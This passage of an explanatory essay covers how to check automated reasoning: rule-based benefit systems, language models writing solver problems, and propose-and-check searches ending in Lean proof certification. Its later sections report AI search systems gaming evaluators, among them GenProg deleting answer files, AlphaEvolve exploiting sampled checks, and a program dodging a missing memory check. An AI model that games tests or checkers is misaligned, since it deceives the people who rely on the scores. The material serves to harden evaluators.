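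Counting how often each rule fires is a better way to catch failures like the amiodarone rule's. Checking that rule against the others would not have revealed the problem, because its logic had not changed. Doctors complain about an alert that appears wrongly, but they rarely notice one that fails to appear. MYCIN's team kept such counts and examined rules that never fired in a set of test cases, since each was either meant for a rare situation or broken. In a hospital, a sudden fall in a rule's count would signal a possible fault.

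### Michigan's MiDAS

Alerts and MYCIN's advice went to a doctor, who could ignore them. In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), through which it could accuse people of fraud and penalize them without an employee reviewing the case.

A federal appeals court summarized the accused workers' account of the process in Cahoo v. SAS Analytics (2019), at a stage when it had to assume that their allegations were true. In simplified form, the logic was:

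1. IF an employer's report of wages conflicts with what a claimant reported, THEN send the claimant a questionnaire.
2. IF the claimant does not reply within 10 days, or gives certain answers, THEN find that the claimant committed fraud.
3. IF the claimant committed fraud, THEN demand the benefits back with a penalty.

The first rule often failed because employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. MiDAS spread each quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a worker earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost the job, and correctly reported no wages for the remaining eight. The $6,500 averages $500 a week, so all eight reports appear false.

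The second rule treated failure to answer a questionnaire as proof of intent, which the law required for fraud. The questionnaire asked people whether they had intentionally given false information. It often went to an online account that they had stopped checking once their benefits ended, so many missed both the questionnaire and the 30-day deadline to appeal.

The penalty could be four times the benefits, plus interest. If the worker in the example had received $300 a week for eight weeks, the state could demand $2,400 back and a $9,600 penalty, plus interest. It collected such debts by taking wages and tax refunds.

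The agency stopped issuing fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. After a federal lawsuit, it agreed to review the findings made since the launch, and reported the results in 2017:

| How MiDAS reached the finding of fraud | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These figures imply about 44,000 false findings of fraud. An earlier review of 22,427 automatic cases had found an error rate of 93%. Cases with some human involvement had about half that rate, 44%, but they may also have been different kinds of case. Even so, an error rate that high shows that human involvement was not an adequate safeguard.

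The state refunded about $21 million. A 2017 law reduced the penalties and barred the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer had identified a discrepancy. An employee now has to examine the facts and decide whether the claimant acted intentionally. In Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement, about a decade after the first accusations.

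### Robodebt

Australia made the same averaging mistake with longer periods. From 2015 to 2019, the Robodebt scheme took people's annual income from tax office records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what they had reported while receiving benefits. Someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could appear to have hidden income. The government expected that person to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were years old.

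The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. A federal judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice against the method before the scheme began. The harm occurred even though the calculation was simple enough for any payroll clerk to understand. That simplicity also made the harm uniform, because one false assumption affected everyone with irregular work.

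### Explanations that arrive in time

Readable rules made these errors traceable. XCON's maintainers could work back from a bad configuration to a wrong rule or component description. Courts and investigators could identify wage averaging as the fault in Robodebt and describe it in a sentence. Such an assumption would be much harder to isolate in a neural network trained to predict fraud.

But early explanation features were designed for the people who consulted the program. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) argues that experts and people seeking advice are more likely to accept a program that can explain its reasoning. MYCIN's explanations went to a doctor, who could reject the advice before it affected the patient. MiDAS needed to explain its accusations to the people it accused, who had no equivalent of MYCIN's WHY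 command and often learned of the accusation only when money was missing.

If the state had written "We assumed that you earned $500 in each of these eight weeks", the worker in the example above could have exposed the mistake with a single payslip, provided that the explanation reached the worker and the state collected nothing until someone had read the reply.

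## Language models that write the problem for a planner or solver

People wrote the rules behind MYCIN, XCON and MiDAS, so someone who knew the subject could have read them before use. A language model can write a formal problem in seconds for a user who may not be able to read it. The main danger is a formulation error, because the faulty problem still runs.

### From the request to the report

Suppose the manager of a clinic asks for a staff schedule in ordinary words. The language model turns the request into variables, constraints and an objective, and then into code for a solver. For a planner, it writes PDDL instead. The solver computes an answer, and a language model usually turns that answer into a readable report. What a program can confirm changes at each step:

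| Step | What a program can confirm | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request to formulas | nothing, without a second interpretation of the request | a missing rule, the wrong aim, the wrong kind of variable |
| Formulas to code | that the code runs and, for some problems, that it matches the formulas | the formulas themselves |
| Code to answer | that the answer is feasible and the best possible, if the solver writes a certificate | anything missing from the code |
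| Answer to report | that the figures match the solver's output | the explanation around the figures |

The solver's guarantee therefore begins at the code and ends at the answer.

In *LLM+P* (2023), an early system, people supplied the PDDL domain model, and the language model wrote only the problem file for a conventional planner. Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) proposed LLM-Modulo, in which language models suggest plans and help write domain models, while outside checkers decide what to accept. For optimization, the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual arrangement to OptiMUS, a 2024 system that writes both the formulas and the code, runs the code, and returns any error messages to the language model for another attempt.

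### A schedule with the rest rule missing

The clinic needs one nurse on each of four 12-hour shifts: Monday day, Monday night, Tuesday day and Tuesday night. Ana costs 200 a shift and Ben costs 250. Each can work up to three shifts, and nobody may work two shifts in a row. Let aᵢ be 1 if Ana works shift i and 0 if not, and let bᵢ be the same for Ben. The language model writes:

minimize 200(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) + 250(b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄)

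subject to aᵢ + bᵢ = 1 for every shift i

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ ≤ 3

b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ ≤ 3

It has left out the rest rule, which needs two more constraints for each pair of neighbouring shifts:

aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁ ≤ 1 and bᵢ + bᵢ₊₁ ≤ 1

The program runs, and the solver reports an optimal cost of 850, with Ben on Tuesday day and Ana on the other three shifts. Ana therefore works from Monday morning to Tuesday morning without a break. The other schedules that cost 850 have the same problem, because any three of four consecutive shifts include two in a row. With the rest rule, the nurses have to alternate, and the cost is 900.

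The solver has made no mistake. Ana can take at most three shifts and Ben must take at least one, so a certificate would confirm the solver's answer. The faulty schedule also looks better, because removing a constraint can never raise the lowest possible cost. A manager who compares two versions by price will therefore tend to choose the one with a rule missing.

Some of the language model's mistakes cause visible failures. If it uses an undefined variable, the program crashes. If it limits each nurse to one shift, the solver reports that no schedule exists. But if it wrongly enters Ben's wage as 150, the solver returns a schedule that is optimal for that wage, without a warning.

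### How often the formal problem is wrong

Work on planning showed early that language models can write a valid problem file that describes the wrong problem. *Planetarium* (2024) compared PDDL problems written by language models with correct versions, and accepted any file that described the same problem, even if it was written differently. Most of the files from OpenAI's GPT-4o were valid and solvable, but well under half described the right problem.

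The most extreme figures for optimization come from ReLoop, a 2026 project that used 190 retail problems with many interacting constraints. Peran and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote programs the solver could solve for 91.1% of the problems, but only 0.5% of its formulations, or about one in the whole set, were correct. For Claude Opus, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%.

Long requests are difficult partly because one mistake is enough to spoil the result. Suppose a language model translates each requirement correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all 10 requirements of a short request right about 60% of the time, but all 50 of a long one only about 8%.

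Results elsewhere are much better. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, gave three language models 100 scheduling, packing and puzzle problems. For each problem, the language model wrote a program that could handle any version of it, and the researchers ran the programs on 4,577 versions in all. They compared three ways of writing the program. In one, the language model devised its own search in Python. In the others, it described the problem to the same solver, either through a Python library called OR-Tools or in MiniZinc, a language made for such descriptions. The first figure in each cell is the share of all versions answered correctly within 256 seconds, and the figure in brackets is the share of returned answers that were correct:

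| Language model | Own search in Python | OR-Tools | MiniZinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63% (81%) | 70% (89%) | 52% (92%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61% (86%) | 72% (88%) | 54% (93%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29% (61%) | 44% (84%) | 30% (89%) |

Most of the unanswered cases ran out of time, so the user at least knows that something went wrong. Wrong answers are more serious, and even with a solver, between one in 13 and one in six of the returned answers were wrong. Stronger models released since this test probably have lower error rates.

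DeepSeek-V3.2 was tested on both sets of problems. On the set of 100, 84% of the answers it returned through OR-Tools were right, but it formulated almost none of the retail problems correctly. Many of the 100 problems are variations on classics from public collections, which the language models may have learned in training. A company's own rules are more likely to resemble those in the retail set, at least in how many of them interact.

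Peran and colleagues report that between 15% and 54% of the reference answers in common benchmarks are wrong. Most tests also compare only the final cost, which an incorrect program can get right by chance. For example, if Ana and Ben both cost 200 a shift, every schedule costs 800, so the program without the rest rule passes.

Experts who check the formulas and code find many such cases. In *OptArgus* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues collected 6,292 outputs from 13 language models on 484 problems and had specialists in operations research label the errors. Up to 31.1% of a language model's outputs with the right optimal value still had a fault in the formulas or the code. Across all the outputs, the specialists found 1,126 with errors in the variables, 675 with errors in the code, 571 with errors in the constraints and only 92 with a wrong objective. A typical variable error allows fractions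 where only whole numbers make sense, like the 2.2 trucks in the first section.

### Why the answers were wrong

In the OR-Tools programs, 837 of 939 wrong answers broke a constraint of the original problem, as Ana's schedule does. Wang and colleagues examined 750 of these by hand and assigned each to a cause:

- 38% came from programs that left out one or two rules from a long description.
- 36% came from programs that wrote the answer in a different form from the one the checker expected. In a problem about exchanging kidneys, for example, all three language models recorded an unmatched pair as matched with itself, which the checker rejected.
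- 16% came from programs that applied the formula for a similar, better-known problem. In one case a buyer could skip cities, but two of the language models required a visit to every city, as in the travelling salesman problem.
- 10% came from programs that misinterpreted a special number in the data. GPT-5.3-Codex treated a fuel cost of zero as meaning that there was no road, when it meant that travel was free.

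Almost half of these errors, those in the second and fourth groups, involve conventions that the descriptions rarely stated. A human programmer might have made the same mistakes, though a careful one would have asked which conventions to follow.

Adding a request for an efficient program to the instructions made some results worse. The share of versions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly through OR-Tools fell from 44% to 37%. The language model had added constraints meant to narrow the search, and some were false. Across the experiment, programs typically ran only 3 to 12% faster. Wang and colleagues recommend that language models describe the problem and leave the search to the solver.

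### What feedback from the solver can fix

The easiest remedy is to give the language model the solver's error messages and let it try again. But Peran and colleagues report that only 21 to 31% of failures are pure coding errors, and the rest produce no message. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a language model review and revise its failed programs three times. The model corrected 66.7% of the programs that had crashed or reported "no solution", but only 21.4% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. The benchmark has only about 100 problems, so both percentages come from small samples.

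Planners can give similar feedback. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it with a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, to write problem files for existing domain models. At first, 76% of the files were valid PDDL, and the planner could solve 10% of those. Training on examples raised the figures to 86% and 80%. Feedback from the planner then added less than one percentage point to the share it could solve. After this, 81% of the files led to the same outcome as the correct file, usually through a very similar plan. The test was easier than a real request, because a program wrote each problem description by listing every fact in the correct file.

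Such feedback is also one-sided. If a file omits the road from Paris to London, the planner can't find a way to deliver the package, and its failure points toward the missing fact. If the file includes a road that doesn't exist, the planner succeeds and the revision stops. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes the whole domain model and finishes as soon as any of its planners solves one sample problem. Leaving out a precondition usually makes a problem easier to solve, so this check catches models that forbid too much but tends to miss those that allow too much.

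A system that keeps revising the problem until the solver succeeds can introduce an error. If Ben can work only one shift, no schedule satisfies the rest rule, and the manager needs to know that. The system could instead delete the rule, and the solver would then return a schedule that breaks it.

### Altering a number to see whether the answer changes

ReLoop looks for missing constraints without relying on error messages. It changes a number in the problem and solves it again, and if the best value doesn't change, a constraint may be missing. In the clinic example, a tester could reduce the required rest from one shift to none. A correct program's cost would fall from 900 to 850, while the faulty program would return 850 both times.

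The test is less clear when a constraint is present but doesn't affect the best schedule. Raising Ben's limit from three shifts to four changes nothing, because the best schedule gives him only two. Treating every unchanged result as an error will therefore cause false alarms, but ignoring unchanged results will miss constraints that were left out. If a rule has no number, such as "Ana and Ben must not both work on Monday", the tester has nothing to alter. Altering a wrong constraint can also change the result as much as altering the right one.

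ReLoop raised Claude Opus's share of correct formulations on the retail problems from 22.6% to 31.1%. It did much less well in another test. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,897 outputs in which a language model's formulas and code described different problems. ReLoop flagged only 181 of them (9.5%), although it raised almost no false alarms. The test is somewhat unfair to ReLoop, because ReLoop checks how a program behaves and does not compare the program with the formulas.

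One error ReLoop missed was in a transport problem. The formulas required at least as many planes as boats, but the code required at least as many boats as planes. The best plan used only trains, so both versions gave the correct value of 623, and ReLoop approved the program with full confidence. The code would have given a wrong answer as soon as planes became worth using.

### Reading the model back in plain language

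A description in plain words can help a user who can't read the constraints themselves. In *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates the finished formulas back into words, and a second step compares the result with the structure of the original request. The system does the same with the solution. For the clinic, it might produce "Ana works Monday day and then Monday night", and the manager could spot the problem at once.

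Using GPT-4o-mini, the system solved 64.3% of the problems in five benchmarks, compared with 50.6% for OptiMUS. But in the system's automatic form, a language model also judges whether the description is acceptable, and that judgment is often wrong. In the ORSMT test, Opt-Verifier flagged 87% of the outputs whose formulas and code differed. It also flagged 58% (4,576 of 7,867) of the outputs whose formulas and code agreed exactly.

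Zhang and colleagues count all 4,576 as false alarms. That is too many, because formulas and code can agree and both be wrong, and only 4,588 of the 7,867 outputs had the correct answer. But even if every output with a wrong answer was flagged, about 1,300 of the alarms were for outputs with correct answers, more than a quarter of all such outputs. In one false alarm, the language model rejected an optimal assignment that cost 34 in favour of one whose costs were 4, 9, 12, 6 and 6. It gave their total as 34 when they add up to 37, so ordinary code should do this arithmetic.

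Dividing the review into parts reduces false alarms. When Li and colleagues asked a language model to review 484 correct optimization models in a single pass, it reported at least one error in 52% of them. With separate reviewers for the objective, variables, constraints and code, the figure fell to 15%. The divided review also found real errors more reliably, but it was still not dependable, scoring 0.62 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms.

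### Simplified test cases

A single case is often easy to judge, even when the whole formal model is difficult to check. *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver to find three cases for each constraint: one well within the limit, one exactly at it and one beyond it. The language model then decides from the original request alone whether each case is allowed. If its answer disagrees with the program's, that suggests an error.

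In one example, a timber firm can store 200,000 units, but the program mistakenly divides this by 10,000 and enforces a limit of 20. The solver produces a case with 21 units in storage, which the program forbids. The language model finds no reason to forbid it, which exposes the mistake. To test the objective, the system takes the program's best solution, hides one value, such as the total profit, and asks the language model to work it out from the other values.

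These cases start from the constraints in the program, so none of them directly tests a rule that the program lacks. They might still reveal the clinic's missing rest rule by accident, because the case in which Ana works exactly three shifts must include two in a row, and the language model may object to it.

Abdul Rahman and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks. The figures are averages across them:

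| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers that were correct | 65.5% | 72.8% |
| Answers passing every check that were correct | 91.5% | 78.5% |
| Correct answers that passed every check | 34.2% | 23.0% |

With GPT-4o, a full pass is useful evidence that an answer is correct, but about one in 12 answers with a full pass was wrong, and two-thirds of the correct answers didn't get a full pass. With DeepSeek-R1, about one in five answers with a full pass was wrong.

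Some of these wrong answers passed because the language model misread the request in the same way twice. In one problem, bus drivers work eight hours, or two four-hour periods. Each variable should have counted the drivers who start work in a period, but the program treated it as the number present in that period, so drivers could work only four hours. The language model used the same interpretation when it checked the cases, and every check of the hidden values succeeded. At the clinic, a language model might take "two shifts in a row" to mean two night shifts in a row, both when it writes the program and when it checks the cases.

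It is not safe to assume that a different language model would avoid the mistake. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, programs from all three language models gave wrong answers on the same five of the 12 problems.

### Proving that the formulas and the code agree

Logical equivalence checks search every possible plan instead of testing sample cases. ORSMT converts the formulas and the code into exact logic, then uses an SMT solver to look for a plan that one allows and the other forbids. If no such plan exists, the two versions permit exactly the same plans. A further query checks that they rank those plans in the same order.

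If the clinic's formulas include the rest rule and the code does not, the search finds a schedule such as the one with Ana on both Monday shifts. It can't miss a difference through a poor choice of test cases. It typically takes less than a second on problems with fewer than 100 constraints, but it settled only four of 14 problems with 1,000 or more constraints within ten seconds. It also handles only linear constraints.

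Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 18,204 outputs from six sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from 2024. The formulas and code matched in 43% of the outputs at first and in 88% after automatic repairs. The share of outputs with the correct answer rose from 27% to only 40%, so fewer than half of the outputs with a proven match were right.

In one example, a request about four tour packages set minimum quality levels, but both the formulas and the code left them out. The cheapest plan was then to run no tours, at a cost of 0, when the correct answer was 16,300. Making the formulas and code match did not change that result.

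ORSMT can also compare a model with formal translations of individual sentences from the request. In the tour problem, this comparison reveals the missing quality rules. The comparison depends on those translations being correct, and if a sentence has no translation, ORSMT leaves it undecided. Every check against the request needs a second interpretation of the request, and the check is reliable only if that interpretation is correct.

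### One model to inspect, or a new one for each request

Someone who knows the work is best placed to supply a second interpretation, but can't study new constraints for every request. A language model can instead write a reusable model of the clinic's rules, which an expert inspects once. Each week only the data change, such as names, wages and days off. Suppose the first inspection takes three hours and each week's data take two minutes to check, while a newly written problem takes 20 minutes to check. The two approaches take the same total time over ten requests, and after that the reusable model saves time. It also needs no further work from the language model. Peran and colleagues expect that saving to matter even when language models are much stronger.

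A reusable model is also easier to test. Wang and colleagues typically ran each program on about 60 versions of its problem, and a faulty program often failed repeatedly. On a puzzle about placing coins in a grid, each language model's program gave 25 wrong answers. A tester who knew a few of the correct answers would probably have noticed the errors. A program written for one request gives only one answer, and usually nobody knows the correct answer to check it against.

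In planning, the domain model is the reusable part. The ten domain models tested by Liu, Kong and colleagues have between 14 and 109 preconditions and effects, few enough for a specialist to read in one sitting. Their system aims to work without that specialist, and it keeps each finished model fixed for ten further problems. This gives up the main advantage of reuse, because the system itself checks only that a planner can solve one sample problem.

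Reuse has risks too. A mistake that the inspection misses affects everyone, as wage averaging did in Michigan, so the inspection has to be more thorough than a check of a single schedule. The rules will also change, and somebody has to review each change, as XCON's maintainers did. Even a correct model can be given wrong data. The confusion about zero fuel costs could recur with any new data file, although a form with clearly labelled fields would remove much of that risk.

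There is a strong case for a reusable formal model when work repeats under stable rules, as with staff schedules, deliveries and bookings. Writing a new formal problem makes more sense for a one-off request, provided the user reads a plain description of both the rules and the answer before acting.

Many requests fall between these two. If the clinic's manager adds that Ana can't work on Tuesday, the language model can enter this in a field for unavailable shifts. If the manager asks that two trainees never work together, and the reusable model has no such rule, the system should report that it can't yet handle the request rather than silently ignore it, which would repeat the error of the missing rest rule.

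## Language models that propose and programs that check

In the clinic example, the language model wrote the problem and a solver found the answer. Developers can also reverse the roles, so that the language model proposes answers and a program checks them. Some of the most reliable results in AI come from this arrangement, including AlphaProof's solutions to three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which the proof assistant Lean checked. But a language model can produce thousands of candidates, so even a small gap in the checker will probably let some bad ones through.

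### How the search works

In the simplest version, the language model generates candidates independently and the program accepts or rejects each one. In a directed search, the program scores the candidates, the language model modifies the best ones, and the cycle repeats. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way. For each problem, the user supplies an evaluator, which is ordinary code that runs a candidate program and scores the result. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several.

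*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) explains the loop with a problem about packing circles. In a small version, two equal circles have to fit into a square with sides of length 1, and a candidate is a pair of centres. The score is the largest possible radius, which is half the distance between the centres or the distance to the nearest edge, whichever is smaller:

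| Centres | Half the distance between them | Distance to the nearest edge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7) | 0.283 | 0.3 | 0.283 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the centres toward opposite corners improves the score up to a point, and the best possible radius is about 0.293. If the programmer forgets to check that the circles stay inside the square, the last candidate scores 0.707 and wins, although most of each circle lies outside. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated test while defeating its purpose.

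AlphaEvolve's candidates are often search programs themselves. Each gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, so one call to the language model can lead to millions of trials that each take little compute.

### Rare mistakes and large numbers

If a checker wrongly accepts a bad candidate with probability p, the chance of at least one false acceptance among n independent bad candidates is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a checker that makes this mistake once in 10,000 times, the chances are:

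| Bad candidates | Chance of at least one false acceptance |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

To keep the chance below 1% over 10,000 candidates, the checker can make no more than about one such mistake in a million.

The share of accepted answers that are right also depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose the language model writes 100,000 candidates, and the checker accepts every good one and about one in 10,000 bad ones. If 1,000 candidates are good, the checker also accepts about 10 bad ones, so 99% of the accepted answers are right. If only one is good, it still accepts about 10 bad ones, so 91% of the accepted answers are wrong. A checker that works well on easy problems can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones, which are the problems people most want a large search to solve.

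Directed search can fool a checker in far fewer tries than these figures suggest. Suppose a bad candidate fools the checker only if it has four particular features, and a random candidate has each of them with probability one in ten. Independent guessing succeeds about once in 10,000 tries. But if each feature raises the score a little, a search can keep the features it has found and redraw the others one at a time, which takes about ten tries per feature, or 40 in all.

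*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one candidate with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that most later candidates inherit the trick. Even without a flaw to exploit, keeping the highest-scoring candidates favours those whose scores overstate their quality, as in the optimizer's curse.

### GenProg's repairs

None of this requires a neural network. GenProg, an earlier system, tries to repair a faulty program by making changes and running a set of tests, at least one of which the original program fails. Its developers reported repairing 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined those repairs and two related systems, RSRepair and AE:

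| System | Defects reported as repaired | Repairs that really pass the tests | Correct repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

For 37 of GenProg's 55 defects, the repaired programs gave wrong outputs on tests they had supposedly passed. Some of the test scripts checked only the exit code, which is 0 when a program finishes without reporting an error, so a program that did nothing could pass.

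Another 16 repairs gave the right outputs on the tests but were wrong on other inputs. Of the 110 GenProg patches that really passed the tests, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion. If a feature crashes the program, deleting the feature stops the crash, and the tests still pass unless one of them uses that feature. Some patches also removed safety checks and created security vulnerabilities.

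Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Its patches passed the tests for 27 defects and correctly repaired three, at least as many as any of the more elaborate systems. This suggests that GenProg's more complicated search added almost nothing.

When the researchers corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again on those defects, it produced no patches. The better tests stopped it from accepting bad patches but could not help it generate good ones. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) reports that the correct repairs two newer systems had found for these defects required changes GenProg could not make.

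GenProg's search also had little to guide it. Most of the defects had only one failing test, so a candidate either passed it or scored no better than the original program. The failures therefore came mainly from weak tests and many attempts.

### Stories from digital evolution

Evolutionary algorithms keep the highest-scoring candidates, alter them at random and repeat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results from over 50 researchers. Two of them involve GenProg, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to repair faulty programs. In one, the tests for a sorting program checked only whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg's version returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. In the other, programs were scored on how closely their output matched correct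 answers stored in separate files. One candidate deleted those files, and the evaluator then gave it and other candidates perfect scores.

The deleted files show a danger that the probability calculation leaves out. A candidate that can change the checker can affect how every later candidate is scored, so evaluators should run candidates where they can't access the answers or the scoring code.

The collection can't show how often such things happen, because the organizers asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 and published what they call a "greatest hits" selection. In some of the stories, evolution found a better design than the researchers had thought possible.

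### Loopholes that language models found

The loopholes are similar when a language model, rather than random editing, produces the candidates. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in the evaluator. In some cases, the evaluator tested a condition only at certain points when it should hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is exactly 0 at all of those points, even though it is −1 halfway between them.

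In this example, adding a margin to the check can also cover the points between tests. If the function's slope is never steeper than 2, its value can fall by at most 0.1 between a tested point and halfway to the next. Requiring a value of at least 0.1 at every tested point therefore guarantees that the function is never negative in between.

Another loophole let candidates use information that should have been unavailable to them. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a rank that falls at every step of a procedure in geometry, as evidence that the procedure eventually finishes. In early runs, some candidates based the rank on a count of objects created so far. A rank that tracks elapsed steps can fall every time without showing that the procedure is any closer to finishing.

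*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to search for a rule for which stored data a language model should discard when memory is short. The evaluator never checked that a program had kept only the permitted amount of data, and the search produced a program that exploited the missing check.

Evaluators that are neural networks have less obvious gaps. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2024 project that searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. Another model scored how unsafe each answer was. The search found and favoured prompts so unusual that the scoring model rated safe answers as unsafe.

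### Repairing the evaluator

The memory project's researchers added a line of code requiring each program to keep exactly the permitted amount, corrected the affected programs and tested them again. Adding such a check is the best repair when someone can state the missing condition. But the search later produced a program that violated another condition the evaluator did not enforce, so the researchers discarded it and reported an earlier one. Finding one loophole is a reason to look for others before trusting the next high score.

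The researchers in the project on unsafe answers replaced the scoring model with one that compares answers, which was harder to fool. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes Vesper, a system in which a separate agent reads the code of each candidate that passes. If the agent flags the code as exploiting the evaluator, Vesper doesn't use that candidate as a parent. This should stop an obvious trick from spreading, but the agent can make mistakes, and a long search will tend to keep any tricks the agent misses.

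A more dependable approach is to search with a fast score and certify the final result separately. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) does this for a limit on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices. The search uses ordinary rounded arithmetic, but the researchers then convert the final solution to exact fractions and confirm that it meets every constraint, so a result that depended on rounding errors would fail. Because the strict check is applied only to the final result, it can be slow, and it has few chances to make a mistake. That advantage disappears if people keep searching until something passes.

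Checkers can also reject good work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in the checkers for a set of programming tasks. Of these, 24 caused false rejections and two caused false acceptances. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the language model. The imbalance may partly arise because people tend to investigate surprising failures but not passes. Developers can look for both kinds of defect by testing the checker on a solution they know is right and several they have deliberately broken.

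### Why formal proof works so well

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, provides a much stronger check than GenProg's tests, which covered a few inputs. Its kernel, a relatively small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so an accepted proof covers every case in the theorem. A language model can make any number of failed attempts without harm, as long as the kernel is correct.

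In Georgiev and colleagues' work on one geometric problem, AlphaEvolve found a construction that scored well for many prime numbers, but this did not prove that it worked for all of them. Another AI system, Deep Think, then wrote a general proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean. In higher dimensions the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

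Much larger proofs followed. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had first proved in the 1990s. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI.

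### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

Nobody could read 17 million lines in a day, but volunteers could check them by computer. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. The communities used four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes:

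1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that mathematicians mean? The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the proof with Mathlib's version and found that they matched.
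4. Could the proof rely on a bug in Lean? Several checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it.

Volunteers also looked for hidden assumptions, since a false assumption can be used to prove anything. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one. This check matters because altering the library could change a theorem's meaning without changing its wording.

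*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike that year in errors found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, as AI became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug because that was easier than proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to, but still wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Con-leche and one other checker with such a proof accepted Alpöge's work. Separately written checkers give the protection that the UK flight-plan system lacked when its backup ran the same software.

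The checkers also worked from an exported file that contained only the proof. Lean source code can run commands while it compiles, so malicious code could in principle interfere with a check on the same computer. As a similar precaution, Buzzard had compiled the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in an isolated environment, because AI-written code could, for example, delete files.

### Reading the statement

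The kernel can confirm that a proof matches its statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement is the right one. For the Riemann hypothesis this is manageable. Mathlib's version comes from the project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe. In ordinary notation it is:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6 or another negative even number, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

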